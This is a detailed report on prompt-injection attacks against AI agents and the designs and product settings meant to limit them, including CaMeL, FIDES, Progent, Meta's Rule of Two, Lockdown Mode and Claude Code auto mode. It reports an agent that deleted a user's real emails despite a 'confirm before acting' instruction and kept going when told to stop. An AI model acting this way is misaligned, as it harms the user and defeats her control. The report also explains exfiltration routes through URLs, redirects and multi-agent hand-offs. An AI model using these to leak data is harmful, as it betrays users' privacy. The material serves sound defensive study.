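Anthropic's professionals found the browser test's attacks by working against Opus 4.7, so the attacks were not a random sample. The company then ran them against later models, and cautioned in May that they might miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8. If the July test reused them, as the matching figures suggest, the same caution applies to Opus 5, and even more to auto mode. In that case, the zero means that strong attacks developed against an older model no longer work once the new filters are running. This is a real achievement,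 but nobody in that test was trying to get past auto mode in particular.

OpenAI recorded no violations in several tests of whether Astra respects restrictions. Six days after publishing the results, it revised the document to stress that the absence of failures in a test doesn't establish that a model will behave reliably elsewhere. Those tests concern the model's own conduct, not prompt injection, but the same reasoning applies to injection.

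### Is browser injection nearly solved?

Some people read the July figures as a turning point. The Decoder headlined its article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but explained that the zero result holds only with auto mode on. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said that Opus 5's resistance to injection excited him more than any of its other scores and called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

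A current product with its filters on may already be close to safe against people who only copy known attacks. Attacks beat Opus 4.8 in 81 of the 129 environments, and two months later the best combination of model and filters stopped them all. Even without filters, Opus 5 cut the rate of successful attempts from 31.5% to 3.70%. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 with a new version of its browser extension and improved safeguards, an automated attacker still succeeded 1.4% of the time on an earlier test. Anthropic wrote then that a rate of about 1% "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent was immune.

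But Anthropic has reported near-zero success rates before. On its previous browser test, attacks on Opus 4.8 almost never succeeded. Anthropic then paid professionals to look for new attacks, and the rate without safeguards rose to 31.5%. Something similar happened with the coding test. The standard version of Shade found no successful attack on Anthropic's latest models, so Gray Swan trained a stronger version, which broke Opus 4.8 in 57.5% of scenarios within 200 attempts. In both cases, the low rate reflected the attackers' limits at least as much as the model's strength. Google's Gemini 4 Argon similarly resisted attacks from weaker models but not from a copy of itself.

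Schneier on Security accepts that the Opus 5 results are impressive and that injection remains unsolved. It says that prevention is impossible in the general case, but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". The evidence fits the claim about specific cases well. The claim that prevention is impossible in general goes further than the existing proofs, as explained earlier, but the difference is small for a buyer, because a low success rate can't rule out a successful attack whether or not one must exist.

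The two sides disagree less about the figures than about what "solved" should mean. A spam filter that stops 99.9% of junk mail has solved spam for most purposes, because the odd message that gets through does little harm. But when an agent can send files or spend money, a single malicious message that gets through can do serious harm, and an attacker may spend a week perfecting it. Dziemian and colleagues note that an agent may process thousands of outside texts a day, so even a low attack success rate is a meaningful risk.

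Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. The most useful test would give skilled, informed outsiders a long time to attack Opus 5 with auto mode on. Anthropic held a similar one-week public contest for Opus 4.8, though without the product safeguards, and in July it was still preparing one for Opus 5. Dziemian and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, already recommend that developers restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text away from the decisions that control it, however well the model has been trained.

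## What can system design guarantee, and at what cost?

Developers who restrict an agent in code usually assume that some attack on the model will succeed. Even if a message to the email assistant gives a stranger full control of the model's output, a limit in code still holds, because the surrounding software determines what that output can cause.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Disabling the agent would satisfy this principle, so the difficulty is satisfying it while keeping the agent useful.

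### Privileges that drop with the text

One way to apply the principle is the rule mentioned earlier, that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. To enforce it, software needs a record of who may have written each piece of text. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system from Microsoft called FIDES that keeps such records as labels. A label can list everyone who may have written a piece of data and everyone who is allowed to read it. When the software combines two pieces *x* and *y*, it computes the new label like this:

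writers(*xy*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Suppose the user's inbox holds a message from a colleague, Anna, and one from a stranger. The possible writers of a summary of both messages include Anna and the stranger. Only the user may read the summary, because neither sender was meant to see the other's message.

Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against two policies. The first allows a consequential action only if nobody untrusted could have influenced it. The second allows information to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read it, which limits the damage even when an attacker has chosen the action.

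Costa and colleagues tested these checks on AgentDojo, using a simpler label that marks data as either trusted or untrusted. Without the checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, compared with none when the checks were on. But the checks also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 75% to 37% for office tasks and from 93% to 20% for Slack tasks.

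The agent lost so many tasks because a single untrusted email lowers its privileges for everything it does afterwards. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the same problem and proposes keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, works this way. It builds on Willison's 2023 idea of using one model with privileges and another without. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how the parts fit together. Suppose the user asks the email assistant to summarise the unread messages and send the summary to anna@example.com.

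The planning model receives this request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

```
messages = read_unread()
summary = reader("Summarise these messages", messages)
send_email(to="anna@example.com", body=summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It fetches the messages and stores them as `messages`, without passing them to the planning model. On the next line, it passes them to the second model, here called `reader`, which has no tools. If the stranger's message tells `reader` to forward the user's files, the model may well follow that instruction, but it can only produce text, which the interpreter stores as `summary`.

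The interpreter also tags each value. The tags record where the value came from and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends the design. Before the program sends the email, a policy (a small function written in advance) checks the proposed call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". The address came from the user, so it is trusted. The summary came from other people's mail, which Anna was not entitled to read, so a strict policy would deny the call. A looser policy might treat the user's request as permission.

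No wording in an email can make the assistant send files to the stranger, because the program has no line that does this. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new action.

The policies matter most when an argument comes from an email. If the user asks the assistant to send a report to the address in the latest message, a hostile message could supply the attacker's address even though the program is fixed. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that when CaMeL ran without its policies, 138 of 141 injections in one category of attack succeeded with the model MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

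In the same reruns, a user task asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the planning model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file requested. With the policies off, the attacker could again control the agent. CaMeL's original evaluation had also counted two injections as successful. In one, the agent made a payment ordered by a document that the user had told it to obey, a kind of attack that CaMeL's designers say it isn't meant to stop. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews, and the benchmark wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

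In a larger rerun, *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL with 15 openly available models, most of them small. Of 13,935 attacks, 2,322 succeeded against undefended agents and 20 against CaMeL, with 17 of those 20 on a single model. The attack was a standard one from the benchmark, but this weakens the result less than it usually would, because CaMeL's protection against an unplanned action does not depend on how the attack is worded.

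The guarantee can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no policies on data. A coordinator asked the second agent to fetch data about job applicants from a database, then told the third to send a summary to Julie on Slack. The coordinator included the summary in its instruction, and the third agent treated the whole instruction as coming from its user. An attacker's text in the database could therefore change the third agent's plan and make it email the applicants' data to an outside address.

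Multi-CaMeL addresses the gap between agents by sending trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On a benchmark of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is an average over the benchmark's attacks, so it is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who knows about the gap.

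### When the plan depends on the email

Some requests can't be fully planned until the relevant emails are read. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The planner needs information from the emails without being exposed to their text.

FIDES stores untrusted text in variables, much as CaMeL does, and lets the planner query a second model, which has no tools, about that text. The planner can require a yes-or-no answer, and the software prevents the second model from producing anything else. That answer carries one bit of information, too little to contain an instruction. If the answer is "yes", the planner has the software create the event, using details that the second model extracts and the planner never sees.

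A false answer can still do harm. The stranger could invent a meeting, and the assistant would put it in the calendar. If the planner asked whether an invoice was genuine and paid it when the answer was yes, a single false yes could cost the company a lot of money. The restriction on answers prevents the stranger from choosing a new action, but the designer still has to consider which actions should depend on a stranger's honesty.

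With its policy checks on, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. It completed an average of 50% of tasks across the benchmark's four environments, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent under the same checks and 84% for the ordinary agent with no protection. For a buyer choosing between a protected and an unprotected assistant, the fall from 84% to 50% matters more than the gain from 42% to 50%, which the paper advertises as completing 8% more tasks. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, reduced the loss. In the travel environment, for example, FIDES completed 68% of tasks with o1, up from 41%. These tests left out the restricted answers, which Costa and colleagues considered unnecessary for most of the benchmark.

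The perfect security result also depended on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every kind of field that an attack in the benchmark used, but a company has to label its data without knowing where the next attack will appear. On the other hand, they treated the text of every email as untrusted, even from coworkers, and a company that can verify its own staff's messages might lose fewer tasks.

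### Patterns for narrower products

CaMeL is a combination of two of the six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, the dual-model pattern and the one in which the agent writes a program before reading untrusted data. The other four are simpler and suit products with narrower jobs:

- An action selector uses the model only to match a request to an entry in a fixed list, such as "send a link to the last order". The results never return to the model, so text in them can't influence it.
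- Plan-then-execute fixes the list of tool calls before the agent reads anything. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, a hostile calendar entry can change the text of the email but not who receives it.
- Map-reduce gives each document to a separate model that can return only a restricted answer, such as whether the file is an invoice. A hostile file can get itself wrongly classed as an invoice, but it can't affect the treatment of other files.
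- Context minimisation removes text that the model no longer needs. A customer-service bot might turn a request into a database query, then delete the customer's words before composing its reply, so that they can't talk it into offering a discount.

These patterns require the designer to decide in advance what the product is for. That is easy for a bot that answers questions about orders, and the bot loses little by giving up abilities it never needed.

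### Permissions for each tool call

CaMeL and FIDES require developers to rebuild the agent. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) can be added to an existing agent because it checks the agent's calls before they reach its tools. Its policy lists the tools the agent may use and the arguments it may give them, and Progent blocks all other calls.

In their example, the user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The list turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account, so a model that manages the policy proposes adding permission to read mail and post to Slack. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the proposal with the current policy. If *P* is the set of calls the agent may make now and *P′* the set it could make under the proposal,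 the change takes effect automatically only when

*P′* ⊆ *P*

This proposal allows new calls, so it needs approval. Later the agent learns the user's Slack name, and the policy model proposes allowing posts only to that name. This removes permissions, so the software accepts it at once. If a hostile message then tricks the policy model into proposing permission to send email, the solver identifies the proposal as an expansion of permissions, and the user can refuse it. The user has to notice that the request makes no sense, even if they don't recognise the message as hostile.

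Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept the agent about as useful as before, even though the software approved every expansion of the policy to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval, so a careful user would not have to review something at every step.

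Progent guarantees that the agent can't gain permissions without approval, but not that its initial permissions are narrow enough. A model writes the first policy from the user's request, and if that policy allows mail to any address, the solver will never flag a message to the attacker.

### Removing one of three abilities

Many buyers combine tools they didn't build and can't add an interpreter or a policy checker to them. They can still follow Willison's advice to avoid combining private data, untrusted content and outside communication, which he calls the lethal trifecta. It works because, to steal data, an attacker has to get text to the model, the model has to have access to private data, and something has to send that data back to the attacker.

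The last of these abilities is hard to remove completely. Willison notes that stolen information can leave through any tool that can make a web request, even one that only loads an image, or through a link that the user clicks. A single tool may also provide all three abilities, so a buyer learns very little from counting the tools.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) develops this idea into a rule for developers. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties in a session until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection. The properties are processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

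Meta applies the rule to an email assistant in three ways. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, which keeps strangers' text out. It could work without private data, for example in a test environment. Or it could read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. Only the last option would be useful to most people, since an assistant that skips strangers' mail would miss new customers.

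An agent may also change its configuration during a session. Meta describes one that starts by browsing the internet, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. Communication has to be cut off first because an agent that has already read a hostile page can't be allowed both secrets and a way to send them.

Willison welcomed the addition of "changing state" because an attacker can do damage without stealing anything. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), he writes that any change triggered by untrustworthy input calls for great caution. But he soon objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrustworthy input and the ability to change state as safe, although it can cause harm even without private data. For instance, an agent that reads public comments and edits a public web page might publish whatever a commenter wants.

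The other pairs have problems too. An assistant with private data and untrusted input but no way to act can still give the user a false answer. Changes made in one session can also undermine a later one. If an agent reads a hostile page and saves a note, and a later session treats the note as trusted, the attacker's text reaches a session that may have private data and a way to send it.

The rule is meant to prevent the worst consequences of prompt injection. Meta says it does not cover lesser ones, such as misinformation in an answer, and does not claim that the rule is enough. The rule is most useful as a quick test for serious gaps. An unsupervised assistant with all three properties has one, whatever its vendor reports about the model.

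### What still gets through

None of these designs ensures that the assistant tells the user the truth. In CaMeL and FIDES, the model that reads the stranger's message also writes the summary, and Costa and colleagues note that a message could make it write an empty one. If the user misses a deadline as a result, or pays a bill because the summary calls it urgent, the attack has succeeded even though every tool call was permitted. Shi, He and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that affect only the agent's text. When calculating their attack success rate, Xu and colleagues left out 20 AgentDojo test cases per model because the attacker's goal in those cases was to put a sentence in the final answer, which their design does not prevent.

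Information can also leak through a channel that the policy allows. If the user asks the assistant to reply to a message from the attacker, the attacker is the correct recipient. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even with a fixed plan, the attacker's message could make the assistant include confidential details in the reply, possibly hidden from the user. FIDES could block the reply if its labels showed that the attacker may not read those details.

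But FIDES tracks only direct flows of data. Suppose the assistant books a meeting only if a confidential email mentions a merger. Anyone who knows this and sees the booking can infer that the email mentioned a merger, although the assistant copied no text. Preventing this would have required forbidding almost every visible action after the agent had read anything confidential, which Costa and colleagues judged too restrictive. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) argues that software tracking untrusted influence in agents must follow it through rewording, decisions and memory as well as copying. Cai and Wen's system finds more such influence than FIDES, but it works offline, so it is more useful for investigating an attack than for stopping one in progress.

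Policies may be wrong. *SPA* (2026) points out that detailed rules for individual tools can express limits that simple labels can't, but that the guarantee then depends on each rule being correct and complete. If a company restricts its email tool but forgets that calendar invitations also send text to outsiders, the interpreter will allow a leak through an invitation.

How much protection an approval gives depends on whether the user checks the request and can spot a problem. Meta notes that some users confirm warnings blindly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that an email is fairly easy to review on a desktop screen but much harder to review when a voice assistant reads it aloud, and that even a careful user may miss hidden text. Approvals work best when they concern something the user can judge at a glance, such as an unfamiliar recipient, and are rare enough that the user still reads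 them.

### What the protection costs

Xu and colleagues compared several of these designs under the same conditions. The table gives averages or totals over all 15 models. IPIGuard fixes a graph of permitted tool calls before the agent reads anything, and DRIFT checks calls against a planned sequence and a list of expected arguments. CapLite is Xu and colleagues' own design. Tokens are a rough measure of the computing used.

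| Design | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

CaMeL completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent and used more than three times as many tokens. Much of this difference is due to weak models. CaMeL needs a model that can write a working program, and one of the 15 models failed in 68% of cases. Repeated attempts to repair faulty programs added to the token count. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, the share of cases without a working program fell from 22.9% for the smallest model to 3.3% for the largest.

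The loss is probably smaller with the best current models, but it has not disappeared. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss from multi-CaMeL tended to shrink as models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest ones they tested. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark whose attacks adapt to each defence, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but also caused the largest loss of ordinary tasks on four of five models. The loss from Progent was at most seven percentage points.

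The designs also fail differently when a model makes mistakes. A faulty CaMeL program usually doesn't run, so the user's task fails, whereas a faulty Progent policy may permit too much and let an attack succeed. Attacks succeeded against Progent on 14 of the 15 models, and within the two model families that Xu and colleagues compared, they succeeded more often against the larger models. A vendor that lets a model write its security policy is therefore still relying on the model for security, even though code enforces the policy.

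Writing policies by hand avoids this but takes work, and the right policy may change with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent should be able only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and by then it has read untrusted text. Starting over would be safe, but the agent would forget the earlier conversation. Costa and colleagues used three general policies for all of AgentDojo. This took much less work, but the policies also blocked legitimate tasks.

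CapLite is designed to avoid both drawbacks. Fixed rules use the tools' names and descriptions to separate those that only read from those that change something. A model reads the user's request and produces a fixed list of changes before it reads any outside text. Code then carries out a change only if its recipient, amount or other critical detail appears exactly in the user's request, or if the user confirms it. No model writes a policy, and people don't have to write one for each task. No attack succeeded in the tests, including attacks designed specifically against CapLite, and CapLite used fewer tokens than the undefended agent.

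It still completed fewer than half as many tasks as that agent. In 43% of its failures, the model's list omitted a change that the task needed, which a better planner might have included. In another 8–12%, CapLite asked for confirmation, and the test counted a failure because it had no user to answer. A person who asks the assistant to write to "the supplier from last week" would have to confirm the address. This is a minor inconvenience in an office, but it could seriously delay a job that runs overnight, when no one is there to answer.

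Other recent work tries to recover the lost tasks. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that giving sensitive tools to separate agents can reduce the usefulness lost to labels, because untrusted text in one agent then restricts fewer other agents. The analysis used no language model, so it shows what the structure permits but not how well a real agent would perform. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that a design called RANDORI achieves near-perfect security at the usual level of usefulness. If outside researchers confirm this, it would remove much of the case against such limits. But *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that many of these methods add too much running time to be practical for agents that must respond quickly.

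### Can an open-ended agent work under such limits?

Vendors can reply that people want agents so that they don't have to spell out each step. Christodorescu and colleagues accept that an agent that discovers how to do a job must sometimes act on what it reads. An agent summarising issue 745 may find that the issue depends on another and decide to read that one too. This is helpful, but it means that text written by someone else has changed the agent's task.

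The reply is weaker than it first appears for many everyday jobs. Costa and colleagues classified only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as ones where the correct sequence of actions depends on data the agent has yet to read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly expect that a sufficiently flexible plan would not make an email assistant less useful for most purposes. For example, to tell regular collaborators about a holiday, the assistant has to look up their names, but it can plan from the start to look them up and send each of them the same news.

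For banking and Slack, however, the share was about 43%. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and do what it says, and FIDES often blocked these tasks, as intended. Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real requests, so the share of real requests that depend on unread data may be higher.

When outside text must influence an agent's next step, a designer can limit the agent without refusing the task. The agent can ask the user before it gains a new permission, as in Progent, or choose from a short list of actions that the developer considers safe. It can also work freely in an isolated environment that holds nothing valuable, as in Meta's example of a research assistant that browses the web without the user's logins. Each option gives up some convenience or access, but the agent can still do open-ended work.

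The objection does hold for an agent that is meant to take instructions from strangers, use private data and act irreversibly without supervision. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents of this kind are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. A vendor can still sell such an agent by citing a low attack success rate, and some customers may reasonably accept the risk for work where mistakes are easy to undo. The email assistant keeps most of its value under a less ambitious design, in which it reads and summarises everything but asks the user before it writes to anyone the user has not named.

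## Which settings enforce a limit, and which only ask the model to behave?

Most buyers of an AI product see only its settings page, never its design. To tell which settings enforce a limit, it helps to ask whether each one would still stop the action if the model did exactly what an attacker wanted. Buyers then don't have to judge how well the model resists injection, because they are already assuming that the injection worked.

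The checkbox from earlier, "Do not share confidential files", passes this test if ticking it removes outside addresses from the mail tool, but not if it only adds a sentence to the system prompt. The test applies to one particular action at a time, so even the version that passes doesn't stop the model from writing a false summary.

### What Lockdown Mode turns off

Lockdown Mode is an optional security setting in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for large organisations, schools and health care providers. A June update extended it to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves. OpenAI writes that the mode "deterministically disables" tools an attacker could use to steal data.

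Web browsing is the main example. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that requesting a page also sends the page's address to the site, which commonly records it. An address can contain private data, so an attacker who gets a model to request such an address on his own site can read the data in the site's records. The user may not notice, because software often makes such requests in the background, for example to load an image.

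In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads only cached pages, which are copies stored earlier, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. An attacker who fully controlled the model could make it request any address but would never receive the request. Because of this restriction, the user's search results may be out of date or missing.

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists the setting's other restrictions. Agent mode and deep research, which gathers many sources into a report, are unavailable. ChatGPT can't retrieve images from the web or download files for analysis, although users can still upload both. Users also can't approve network access for code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace. This is stricter than a warning, because nobody can persuade the user to allow access.

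If OpenAI has implemented all this correctly, Lockdown Mode passes the test for the routes it closes. An injection can still reach the model, for example in a cached page or an uploaded file, and make its answer wrong. The mode also leaves memory unchanged, so it doesn't itself protect against a false note that the assistant saves and uses in a later conversation.

Connected apps, which let ChatGPT use services such as a company's file store, are the largest remaining gap. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services, and changes to them, where these conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically turn off every app. Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow, so two companies using Lockdown Mode can have quite different protection. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable an action that changes something,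 even in a trusted app, unless they can confirm that an attacker can't see the result. For instance, an app that posts comments on a public page could publish a secret without any web browsing.

The mode is off by default. Personal users have to turn it on in their security settings, and company administrators have to create a role for it and assign people to that role. Personal users can also turn it off for a single chat, and a misleading answer might persuade them to do so. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most users. It also doesn't guarantee that the mode will prevent all data leaks, which may still happen through enabled apps, unexpected combinations of features or new techniques.

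### A label restrains nothing

The February announcement also introduced "Elevated Risk" labels. OpenAI puts them on features that it believes carry risks the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address, most commonly prompt injection. Network access for Codex is one such feature. The label comes with an explanation of what the feature changes and when it is appropriate.

The label fails the test, because a diverted model can do exactly the same things with or without it. It can help a person decide whether to turn the feature on, but it also affects who bears the risk. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the company's standard representations and warranties for generally available services don't cover features with this label.

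The Codex settings screen has both a warning label, which informs the developer, and two settings that restrict the agent. One lists the sites the agent may contact, and the other sets which kinds of web request it may make. OpenAI plans to remove labels as its safeguards improve, so a missing label will mean that the company judges the risk acceptable, not necessarily that it has added a new limit in code.

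### Common settings under the same test

The table applies the test to settings that many products offer. It assumes that each one works as designed.

| Setting | If the model obeys the attacker | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Custom safety instruction | Nothing stops the action | Everything the tools allow |
| Filter sensitivity | The filter may stop the action | The attacker finds an action that the filter accepts |
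| Logged-out browsing | The agent can't use accounts it isn't signed in to | It can leak the conversation or give a false answer |
| List of permitted sites | Software refuses other sites | A permitted site passes data on |
| List of permitted commands | Software refuses other commands | A permitted command is too powerful |
| Sandbox | The agent can't reach outside its isolated environment | It damages what is inside, or uses an opening the user left |
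| Read-only access | The agent can't change the source | It reads a secret and sends it through another tool |
| Confirmation prompt enforced by code | The action waits for the user | The user approves it |

Custom instructions most clearly fail to enforce a limit. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. The software didn't require her approval before the agent could delete messages.

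Filters are harder to classify because they are separate from the model and may stop an action even when the model has been completely diverted from its task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* has unusually detailed figures on how a filter's sensitivity changes the result. Auto mode, which appeared earlier in the browser tests, uses a classifier to review the actions of the coding agent Claude Code. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flagged.

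The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%, but it raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% in 52 real cases where the agent had exceeded its instructions, and from 1.8% to 5.7% in 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. Neither setup caught every dangerous action, and a customer who adjusts a filter's sensitivity faces the same trade-off between blocking harmless actions and missing dangerous ones.

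Anthropic also uses ordinary software to remove web pages, files and tool results from the classifier's input. This is a limit enforced in code, and it prevents a stranger's text in those sources from reaching the classifier directly. But the classifier still has to judge the agent's proposed action, which the stranger may have influenced.

Users can tell auto mode which services to trust and which actions to block. The software inserts these rules into the classifier's prompt, so they are again instructions to a model. Claude Code also has separate "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules, which Yan notes are enforced by the application itself. A customer might forbid the same command in either place, but only the "deny" rule would pass the test.

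Automated review can still help a lot. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automated reviewer switched on. No attacks succeeded against three Anthropic models running auto mode, but the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without it, so there were few successful attacks for auto mode to prevent in this test. The attacks had been developed against an older Anthropic model, and none specifically targeted either company's reviewer, which a serious attacker would do.

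#### Lists of sites and commands

OpenAI recommends that customers with regulated workspaces let Codex use only internal sources or particular trusted sites. Such a list enforces a limit, but a trusted site may redirect requests to another address. If the software checks only the first site, data can end up somewhere that isn't on the list. Restricting the agent to read-only requests doesn't solve this, because the address it sends can contain data.

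Ordinary ChatGPT browsing therefore uses a stricter check. A separate crawler with no access to users' conversations records addresses it finds on the public web. ChatGPT can automatically load an address that exactly matches one in this record, because an address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. Otherwise, the software directs the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. OpenAI says the check aims only to prevent quiet leaks through the address itself.

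*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, argues that the problem is not solved, but that attacks have become more complex. Claude's web tool follows a similar rule, allowing only addresses that the user entered or that its search tool returned. Willison (2026) admired this design, but in July he reported that the researcher Ayush Paul had found a flaw in it.

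A list of permitted commands limits an agent only as much as its most powerful entry does. If a developer lets the agent run Python programs, it can do almost anything the computer allows. Anthropic ignores such broad rules while auto mode is on, because commands that matched them would otherwise never reach the classifier. The company acknowledges that its list of rules to ignore will always be incomplete.

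#### Sandboxes and read-only access

A sandbox confines the agent to certain files and network connections, whatever commands it chooses. Anthropic calls this safe but demanding to maintain, because users have to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. If a developer opens the whole internet to make one task work, the sandbox still protects files outside the permitted folder but no longer keeps the files inside it secret.

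Read-only access has a similar gap. OpenAI tells administrators that reading from a trusted app is less risky than writing to it, but that the app can still supply the sensitive data an attacker wants to steal. An assistant that can read the payroll file and send email can leak the file even if it can't edit it. Read-only access works best against deletion and tampering, and it protects secrets only if administrators also block every way to send data out.

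### When the limit depends on a person

Confirmation prompts let an agent keep powerful tools while a person makes the final decision. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) count such prompts as deterministic enforcement when the software always waits for the user. Even then, whether an attack fails depends on the user's choice.

Michael and Roesner tried five agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission policy covered, with no way to approve actions in advance. Claude and Codex also asked by default, but seemed to use automated reviewers too. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission policies for the remote browser it controls. The researchers complain that commercial products often make users choose between constant questions and an automated reviewer that they can't inspect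 or control much.

People who are constantly asked for permission tend to stop checking what they approve. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless. To test this more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command.

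Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected it. People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands regardless of session length. It blocked 800 commands that people had approved, while people caught only six that it missed.

Anthropic ran this study to support making auto mode the default, and the conditions may have made people perform worse than they normally would. The testers worked in an artificial environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and they didn't know that the study measured their attention to prompts. Still, the effect is large enough that it would be unwise to treat a developer's approval as a reliable barrier. An attacker also benefits from the decline over time, because the reviewer is more tired when the attacker's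 text takes effect late in a long session.

Users also turn off permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permissions or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, which control the computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned off an available confirmation step by setting the software to approve actions automatically.

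Besides fatigue, people approve bad actions because the prompt doesn't give them enough information to decide, as in 31 of the same reports. It might show the name of a script, for example, but not what the script would do to their files. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the related point that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Sending a colleague a spreadsheet looks routine unless the user knows that the agent has just copied confidential salaries into it.

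The problem is older than AI. The same paper cites research from 2010 and 2012 showing that people accept consent dialogs that look like boilerplate, and that few pay attention to permission screens when they install an app. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when pressed for time.

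Yan found that asking people fewer questions doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In the experiment, 113 people with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

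Setting rules in advance cut the average number of approval prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people who did so blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than people who judged every action. They had put off most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the group's 245 unrequested actions, 148 went through, 133 of them with someone's approval. A product can therefore let customers write their own security policy and still leave nearly every difficult decision to an approval prompt.

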